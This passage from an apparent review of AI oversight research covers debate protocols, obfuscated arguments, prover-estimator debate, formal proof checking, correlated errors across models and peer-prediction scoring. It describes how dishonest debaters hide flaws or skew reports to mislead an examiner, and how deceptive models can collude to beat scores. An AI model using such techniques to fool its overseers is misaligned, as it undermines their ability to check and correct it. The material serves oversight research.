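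That number can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million judgments even if K is 1. The researchers advise readers to trust the constants in a computer-checked version of the theorem over these, and someone could probably lower them. But the theorem guarantees only that the number doesn't grow with the length of the computation, so it may still be too large for human judges.

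### Claims in medicine and history

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate their protocol with the question of whether caffeine helps college students learn. A researcher gives the model a plan: find the studies, exclude any with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine their results statistically. The model leaves out one study, estimating a 75% chance that a human rater would find a clear flaw in it. If the rival disputes this estimate, raters examine the study, and the model wins if close to three quarters of them see the flaw.

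This tests whether people would judge that the model carried out the plan. The conclusion can still be wrong. Mock jurors often noticed a missing control group but overlooked subtler flaws, and if the raters do the same, the debate will confirm their mistake. The plan may also be inadequate. If researchers never published the trials in which caffeine had no effect, the model could follow every instruction and still overestimate the benefit.

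Medical judgments also lack the structure that made the sum-check protocol work. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 separate judgments by a physician and the model misreports one. The other 999 stay the same, so an examiner who checks ten at random has only a 1% chance of finding the false one.

According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026), no method can efficiently check every computation that relies on an outside source, such as a physician or a laboratory test, unless the examiner makes further assumptions. In debate, she assumes an honest opponent. In another approach, she assumes that the conclusion would stay the same if a few of the outside answers were wrong. Chiesa and colleagues suggest a third approach, in which the physician or laboratory digitally signs each answer. If an AI system reports that an employee is fit to work at heights, the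 signatures can show that the system didn't invent or alter the physician's judgments, though the examiner still has to trust the physician.

A historical claim fits these methods even less well. Suppose a model attributes an unsigned letter from 1640 to a certain minister because of the handwriting, the phrasing and a reference to a secret meeting. No formula connects these pieces of evidence, so the examiner can't check a random point where a false attribution would almost certainly show. A secretary who attended the meeting and imitated the minister's style would explain the evidence equally well. To decide between the two, the examiner would need further evidence, such as a draft of the letter in the minister's papers, which may not have survived.

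A rival could still help by pointing out a watermark too late for the document or a date when the minister was abroad. But the rival can only challenge what the model has written, and the most important evidence may be a letter the model never mentioned. The rival would have to know about that letter and produce it, and the examiner would have to judge whether it is genuine.

Barnes and Christiano also point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check. A doctor, for example, may recognise a disease because she has seen hundreds of similar patients. If a model knows something in this way, any step-by-step argument it gives may differ from how it reached the right answer, and the model may be unable to find an error in that argument.

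### Formal proof as an independent check

Mathematics fits the assumptions much better, especially when a proof is in a formal language such as Lean. Every step must then follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program can check them all, so the examiner doesn't need a rival or have to judge any of the steps herself. The check works the same way however capable the model is, and whether or not it predicted her questions or tried to deceive her. She only has to trust the checking program and the axioms (the statements accepted without proof).

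Fewer than half of the results in OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts have a complete Lean certificate. An examiner can rerun the check on those results without understanding the proof. For the rest, she depends on people who can follow the argument, or on the kind of questioning that can miss a coherent mistake.

A rival model might help check the manuscripts that have no formal proof. A sign error like the one that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts can be hard to find in a long argument, but it is usually easy to confirm once someone points to the line. Debate with cross-examination is designed for this situation. But if the rival overlooks the error, the examiner gets no warning, whereas a Lean check would not accept the faulty step.

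Even with a complete formal proof, the examiner has to check whether the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. Ordinary cross-examination is useful again here, because a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. She can ask the model what the statement implies in a simple case, or which objects it covers. For the matrix result, she could ask about methods that use division, where the statement and the manuscript differ. Someone who reads Lean can then help her check the answer against the definitions in the Lean file, and neither of them has to judge the proof.

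The same problem can arise when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a Lean version of their theorem about varying judgments. In the printed protocol, the debaters generate the random numbers together, each by questioning a copy of the other, but in the Lean version the numbers come from outside and some constants differ. The computer has checked a theorem very close to the printed one, and a reader has to decide whether the differences matter.

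### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Few arguments outside mathematics are as explicit as a formal proof, and many would be too long to write out. Debaters can avoid writing everything down by narrowing the dispute. In the example of the 1,024 receipts, the model could start by stating only the running total after receipt 512. The rival says which half contains the error, the model gives the running total at the middle of that half, and they repeat these steps. After ten rounds, the examiner has only one receipt to check.

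This could work for arguments too long for anyone to write or read. But in each round the rival has to know which part contains the error. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often prevent this with an obfuscated argument. Such an argument has many steps, at least one of which is false, but neither side can feasibly find the false one.

Prime numbers provide a simple example. If 8,051 were prime, dividing 2^8050 by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 2,274, which proves that 8,051 is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A debater defending the false claim that it is prime can say that 8,051 has no factor from 2 to 50 and none from 51 to 89, which together would make it prime. To show which statement is false, the rival has to find the factor 83.

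Finding the factors is easy for a four-digit number. But for the product of two large primes with hundreds of digits each, nobody knows a feasible way to do it, although a computer can do the remainder test quickly. The rival then knows that one of the two statements is false but not which one. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the rival's proof must contain an error somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge, because the rival could explain that finding an error in a short proof is much easier than finding the factors of a huge number. If nobody finds an error, that is some evidence that the proof is correct. They were more worried by debates about physics problems, such as one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string, where they saw no way to tell the obfuscated arguments from honest ones.

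Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile. One honest argument from their experiments contained about 30 claims before the debaters had worked out even half of it. When the dispute reached individual claims, the two sides often differed only slightly. The largest disagreement in that argument was over a claim that one side considered about 100% likely and the other 96%. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

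Checking a few steps at random doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, an examiner who checks 20 will find the false step 2% of the time. A sound argument passes every time, so the pass factor is 1/0.98, which means a sound argument is only about 1.02 times as likely to pass as the flawed one.

The dishonest debater can argue without knowing where its argument fails, by adding plausible statements that would support its answer. If the answer is wrong, some of those statements are probably false. An honestly mistaken model might produce a similar argument by accident, since each step can look reasonable to it. In either case, asking the model to name the false step doesn't help the examiner, because the model doesn't know which step is false.

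Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are either small enough to search for errors or robust enough to stay correct unless many of their steps are false. Earlier results for debaters with unlimited computing power had suggested that debate could be trusted much more widely.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

The 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoids obfuscated arguments by making the debater write out everything. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues try to keep the shorter form of debate by changing the rival's task. The prover still breaks its claim into subclaims, but the rival, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true.

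The prover then chooses one subclaim and says whether the estimate is too low, too high or about right. If it objects, it gains points for getting the direction of the error right and loses points for getting it wrong. The debaters break down the chosen subclaim in the same way, repeating the process until they reach a question a person can judge directly. Until then, the scoring compares the estimator's probability for each claim with its probabilities for the parts of that claim.

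Suppose the prover supports a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that the estimate is too low, it will gain 0.1 points nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 points once. On average, it gains

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover gains nothing from an argument whose flaw it can't find. A prover that could find the flaw might do better, but the estimator has somewhat more computing power and can use the same abilities, so it could find the flaw too.

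The difficulty is that a true claim may look the same. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but a dishonest estimator still gives each a 90% chance and insists that one of them is false. It is completely wrong about the claim as a whole, yet each estimate is off by only 0.1, so the honest prover has little to gain by correcting any of them. The method therefore needs arguments in which small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability. If each answer about a subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, an argument is stable with parameter ρ if

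P(the conclusion comes out wrong) ≤ ρ · ε.

A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. The paper's example is a drug that works according to two thirds of the studies. If 40 of 60 studies are favourable, 10 of those 40 would have to be flawed for the majority to disappear. To deny the conclusion, an estimator would have to give the favourable studies an average 25% chance of being flawed. Here ρ is 4, and it would also be 4 with 600 studies. For a proof with 60 steps, all of them necessary, the estimator only has to suggest that one unknown step is wrong, which means giving each step a less than 2% chance of being wrong. In that case, ρ is 60.

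An honest prover can win if it can break the claim down into at least one stable argument and knows the answer to every subquestion in that argument. An honest estimator wins on average against false arguments, even unstable ones. When arguments are unstable, the method therefore tends to reject true claims (false alarms) rather than accept false ones.

Many mathematical proofs are unstable in this sense, because one false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. For a claim about a new drug, for instance, Lean could check a statistical theorem while the debaters argue about the quality of the trials.

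The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so a single debate can still end with the wrong result. The computation the estimator needs also grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so the prover can offer only a few at a time. The reward that the theorem guarantees to an honest prover shrinks with every level of the argument. If ρ is 4 and the argument has five levels below the original claim, the guaranteed average reward is only 1/4,096, so training a model to prefer honest arguments may take a great many debates.

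Another limitation is that the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training will find a good estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that one of limited size exists, but they construct it with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step. They point out that nobody can run this procedure, so training would have to find the estimator another way.

An earlier version of the work behind this theorem defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error. People who understood the subject could find this flaw and agree on it, which an obfuscated argument prevents.

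### When the verdict is right but the examiner is misled

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that a debate can be unsafe even when it leads the examiner to the right verdict. A model can usually support a true claim in many ways, and it can choose the one that also serves some other aim.

In their example, the examiner asks only whether a bridge is unsafe. It is, and the debater proves it with true evidence. But the debater selects that evidence to also suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The examiner may get the correct answer about safety and also form a belief about who is to blame without examining it.

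Holland and colleagues studied this mathematically in the version of debate with cross-examination that allows for varying judgments. That version has to tolerate small inaccuracies, because nobody can estimate a probability exactly. A debater can use this tolerance to skew its reports slightly in one direction throughout the debate. No single report is wrong enough for the rival to challenge successfully, and the verdict hardly changes, but over many rounds the transcript can accumulate a good deal of information about something that was never in dispute. Holland and colleagues measured how much information the transcript contains, not whether a human reader would notice it or change her mind.

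They propose that the rival should also be able to challenge a persistent lean across several rounds. Averaging over rounds partly cancels random errors but leaves a constant lean in place, so with 100 rounds the examiner can detect a lean about ten times smaller than she could in a single round, though she has to check more of the debate. The guarantee covers only the kind of lean they analysed, not a debater that presents accurate figures but leaves out the evidence that the bridge's original design was at fault.

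## Comparing the answers of several models

In a debate, a second model looks for the flaw in the first model's argument. The examiner can also ask a second model the same question and compare the answers. This can catch mistakes that further questions to the first model would miss. For example, a machine that correctly multiplies by 7 would disagree with the one that multiplies by 3 on every number except 0, although the examiner wouldn't know which was right.

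Comparing two models' answers helps only where the models make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found some evidence that they do. A large Llama model consistently repeated only 9.6% of a smaller Qwen model's self-consistent errors.

When two models agree, the pass factor of their agreement is r/s, where r is the chance that the second model gives the same answer as the first when the first is right, and s is the chance that it does so when the first is wrong. This is Goldman's ratio for a second opinion.

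Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right, and their errors are unrelated. When the first is right, the second agrees 80% of the time. When the first is wrong, the second is also wrong 20% of the time and picks the same wrong option in a third of those cases, so the two agree about 6.7% of the time. This is s, and the pass factor is 80% divided by 6.7%, or 12. Agreement therefore raises the probability that an answer is right from 80% to 98%.

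Now suppose that the two models are as accurate as before but share more of their mistakes. The second model also misses half of the questions that the first model gets wrong, and when both are wrong, it picks the same wrong option 60% of the time, so s is 30%. For the second model still to be right 80% of the time overall, r has to be 87.5%. The pass factor drops to 2.9, and agreement raises the probability only to 92%.

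### Checking an answer sentence by sentence

*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) describes FINCH-ZK, a tool that makes such comparisons for longer answers. It rewords the question in several ways and sends the versions to several models. It then splits the answer under test into sentences, and a judge model compares each sentence with each of the other answers. A sentence gets 0 points if the other answer supports it, 1 if the other answer contradicts it and 0.5 if neither is clear. The tool labels the whole answer false if the weighted average of any sentence's scores is high enough.

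The researchers tested it on FELM, a set of 847 questions and answers in which people had marked the errors. The table compares it with three alternatives. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were justified. The false-alarm rates and pass factors are calculated from the published figures.

| Method | False answers caught | False alarms | Pass factor | F1, whole answers | F1, sentences |
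|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINCH-ZK | 53.2% | 5.2% | 2.0 | 65.1 | 49.2 |
| FINCH-ZK with samples from one model only | 51.8% | 7.6% | 1.9 | 62.0 | 48.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT (an earlier consistency method) | 53.5% | 9.5% | 1.9 | 62.0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4 as judge, with reference sources | 51.1% | 14.1% | 1.8 | 56.9 | 48.3 |

About 66% of all answers were free of errors, compared with about 80% of those that passed FINCH-ZK. Nearly half of the answers with errors still passed. Using several models instead of one mainly reduced false alarms and hardly increased the number of errors caught.

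This comparison shows what several outside models add to one. It doesn't measure what a second model adds, because the version in the second row already used one. Its samples all came from Claude 4 Sonnet, while the FELM answers date from 2023, before that model existed. Collecting more samples didn't reliably help either, as the F1 score for whole answers was 66.7 with 5 samples and 64.5 with 20.

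FINCH-ZK can also rewrite the sentences it flags. On GPQA-Diamond, a difficult 198-question subset of GPQA, this raised Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.8%, a gain of eight questions, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 68.2% to 76.8%. A plain vote among several models raised Llama's accuracy to 73.7% but lowered Claude's slightly, to 71.2%.

### How often models share a wrong answer

The 60% figure in the second example above is realistic. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, where random choice would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

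Models sold under different companies' names may be the same model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

They also found that more accurate models share more of their errors. According to their statistical model for Helm, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Coming from the same company adds about two percentage points.

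Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their score is 0.42. The published version of the score uses the probabilities the models give each option instead of just their final choices. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its own group. On both question sets, similarity rose strongly with accuracy. It rose only slightly with question difficulty, so the better models' remaining errors don't seem to be alike merely because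 they are on harder questions.

Errors in the answer key could also explain some of the apparent shared mistakes. If the key is wrong, two models may agree on the true answer and researchers will count this as a shared mistake. This would happen more often with good models than with bad ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this problem in a set of rough numerical estimates and flagged 5.5% of the items as possible key errors. Removing them changed the average error that the models shared on an item by only about 5%, so faulty keys were not the main cause, at least in that set.

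Newer models show a similar pattern, though the evidence is less direct. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) asked models to judge which of two replies was better. On one set of pairs, the errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download. On another set, the leading models were hardly more accurate than the open-weight ones, and Gemini's errors were not much more correlated either. The paper doesn't establish why the leading models make similar errors.

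More capable models probably do make more similar mistakes, at least on multiple-choice questions. An examiner who wants a second model capable enough to answer hard questions will therefore tend to choose one that shares the first model's mistakes. A weaker model, though, can underrate the first. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, it gave models more accurate than itself too low a mark, because it counted their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

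### More models, but few independent votes

Asking many models helps less than their number suggests. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine judge models, which makes them worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such item. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited number of judges like these would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones. For the numerical estimates, where the correlation between different models was 0.591, thirty answers from different models were worth 1.65.

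A majority vote can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of questions, so an examiner who counted votes would have passed over a correct answer on about 14% of all questions.

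Models can also repeat the mistakes they share. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and the Claude models chose the same wrong option, GPT-4.1's repeated answers matched about 85% of the time and the Claude models' about 78%. Repeating the question or asking the other model would not reliably have exposed those errors.

Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate how often models share a wrong answer, because one tempting wrong option can attract several models. But *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 18 leading models on GPQA-Diamond questions without the options and concluded that open-ended questions, rather than multiple-choice ones, make models fail together. Models that fail on the same open-ended question may still give different wrong answers, which the examiner would see as a disagreement.

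The examiner can improve her chances of catching errors by choosing the second model carefully. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) gave 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, and asked each question five times. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. For four pairs of models picked to illustrate the range on GPQA-Diamond, the rate ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. Comparing answers from the worst of these pairs would have missed almost half of the cases in which at least one model was wrong.

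Tieman and Markou also found a way to predict shared errors without an answer key. They compressed pairs of replies to 100 open-ended prompts, because a compression program can shorten two texts further when the texts share patterns. They then removed the part of the result that the mix of characters alone could explain. Models whose replies differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. After adjusting for accuracy and for differences in the replies' meaning, the rank correlation averaged −0.216 and was −0.340 on GPQA-Diamond. Since they adjusted for accuracy, the result doesn't show whether better models err more alike. They also haven't tested whether picking models this way catches more errors in practice.

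### Scoring answers by how well they predict each other

Voting is impractical for long answers, since no two will be identical. Peer prediction, a method from economics, avoids this problem. It was designed to get honest reports from people when nobody could check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

Several models, the participants, answer the same question without seeing one another's answers. In each round, one participant is the source and another is the target. A separate and possibly much weaker model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's exact answer, both with and without seeing the source's answer. The source's score is

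log P(target | source) − log P(target).

The score is positive if the source's answer made the target's answer easier to predict. Each participant serves as both source and target, and its final score comes from its rounds as source. The expert never has to judge whether an answer is correct.

In a simple example, a yes-or-no question has two equally likely answers, and the source and the target are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%. Before seeing the source's answer, the expert assigns a 50% probability to each answer the target could give. Afterwards, it assigns 82% to the same answer as the source's and 18% to the opposite. With natural logarithms, the source scores log(0.82/0.5) = 0.49 if the two answers match and log(0.18/0.5) = −1.02 if they don't. The next table shows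 the average score for different strategies.

| What the participants do | Chance that the answers match | Source's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Both report what they believe | 82% | 0.22 |
| The source always says "yes", the target is honest | 50% | −0.26 |
| The source reverses its answer, the target is honest | 18% | −0.75 |
| Both reverse their answers | 82% | 0.22 |

In their first theorem, Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, which means that if all the others are honest, no participant can expect a higher score by changing its own answers. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives a higher score. The theorem assumes that participants and experts share the same beliefs about how participants' answers tend to go together. It covers a participant that changes its strategy alone, not a group that does so together. It also doesn't rule out other equilibria with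 equal scores, and the last row of the table shows that two liars can do exactly as well as two honest models.

"Honest" here means that a model reports its own answer, even if that answer is false. If two models share a mistake, each model's wrong answer makes the other's easier to predict, and both earn points for it. Peer prediction therefore helps against lies but not against the shared mistakes that Kim and colleagues measured.

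The assumption of common beliefs is unrealistic, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. Their second theorem shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when beliefs differ, if the differences are limited and many participants and experts are drawn from the same population. In the yes-or-no example, even if beliefs hardly differed, the formula would require more than 600 participants and as many experts to keep the gain from lying below 0.1 with 95% probability. The experiments were much smaller, so the theorem alone can't explain their results.

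### Weak experts and strong liars

Qiu and colleagues used about 37,000 questions from 85 fields, which the models answered in full sentences. In one experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the only expert was a model with 135 million parameters. It worked better than training on scores from an ordinary judge model with 7 billion parameters.

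The researchers also tested whether they could use peer prediction scores to tell honest participants from deceptive ones. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 0.135 and 7 billion. All participants in a test were copies of one model, some instructed to answer well and others to be false but convincing. For comparison, models of the same sizes as the experts judged the answers directly. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge did worse than chance. Peer prediction separated the two groups better as the size gap between participants and experts widened, including when the participants were more than 100 times larger.

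This contradicts the expectation that a wider gap always weakens the examiner's evidence. Qiu and colleagues attribute it to how much the expert depends on the source. Suppose a strong expert already gives the target's answer a probability of 90%. An honest source might raise this to 95% and a misleading one lower it to 80%, and their scores would differ by only 0.17. If a weak expert starts at 50%, and the honest source raises this to 80% while the misleading one lowers it to 20%, the scores differ by 1.39. The weak expert has to rely on the source, so a misleading source lowers the probability further and gets a much lower score.

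The explanation is plausible, but it can't hold for every gap. An expert too weak to see any connection between two answers would make the same prediction with and without the source, so every source would score zero. The effect must reverse somewhere, and the experiments don't show where. Of the combinations tested for deception, only the 27-billion-parameter participants with the smallest expert exceed a size ratio of 100.

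The trend looks less regular in a further test, in which Qiu and colleagues paired an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model and counted how often the honest one scored higher. The table shows part of the results.

| Expert (billions of parameters) | Qwen2.5 1.5B participants | Qwen2.5 7B participants | Mistral 7B participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM (0.36) | 65.5% | 78.5% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 74.3% | 80.3% | 74.4% |
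| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 73.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 62.4% | 44.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 80.6% | 74.1% | 76.7% |
| Mistral (7) | 67.1% | 67.3% | 53.1% |

For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen participants, the three smallest experts did best. But the highest figure in the table, 80.6%, comes from an expert larger than its participants. If an examiner knows that exactly one of two answers is deceptive and trusts the one with the higher score, a rate of 80% gives her odds of 4 to 1 that she is right, so she would still be wrong about one time in five.

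Parameter count also only roughly measures capability. The gap in these tests is between the expert and the participants, while the source and target are usually equally strong. Another strong model's answer supplies the knowledge that the expert lacks, so the result doesn't show that a weak examiner can question a single strong model more effectively as the gap grows.

Most of the lying models were instructed to lie and had not been trained to fool this kind of score. Qiu and colleagues partly addressed this by testing a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, and they found a similar trend. The trend also held when they mixed models from different families to check whether the score merely rewarded similar wording.

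The scores are relative, so an answer can score higher than another and still be false. They also track correctness much better in some fields than in others. When Qiu and colleagues averaged the results by field, the correlation between score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. For individual answers, it was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion. The corresponding correlations for an ordinary judge were −0.02 and 0.24, so an examiner who has a strong judge she can trust should probably use it.

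Collusion is the main unsolved problem. When Mistral 7B was the expert and one of four participants lied, the liar scored lower than the honest participants, but when two or three lied, the liars scored higher. A smaller expert, with 0.36 billion parameters, still favoured the honest side when half of the participants lied, and gave mixed results when three did. The liars in these tests shared an instruction but had no plan for beating the score. Isolating participants doesn't stop them from following such a plan if they learned it in training, and if they are all copies of one deceptive model, the expert has no honest answer to compare with the others.
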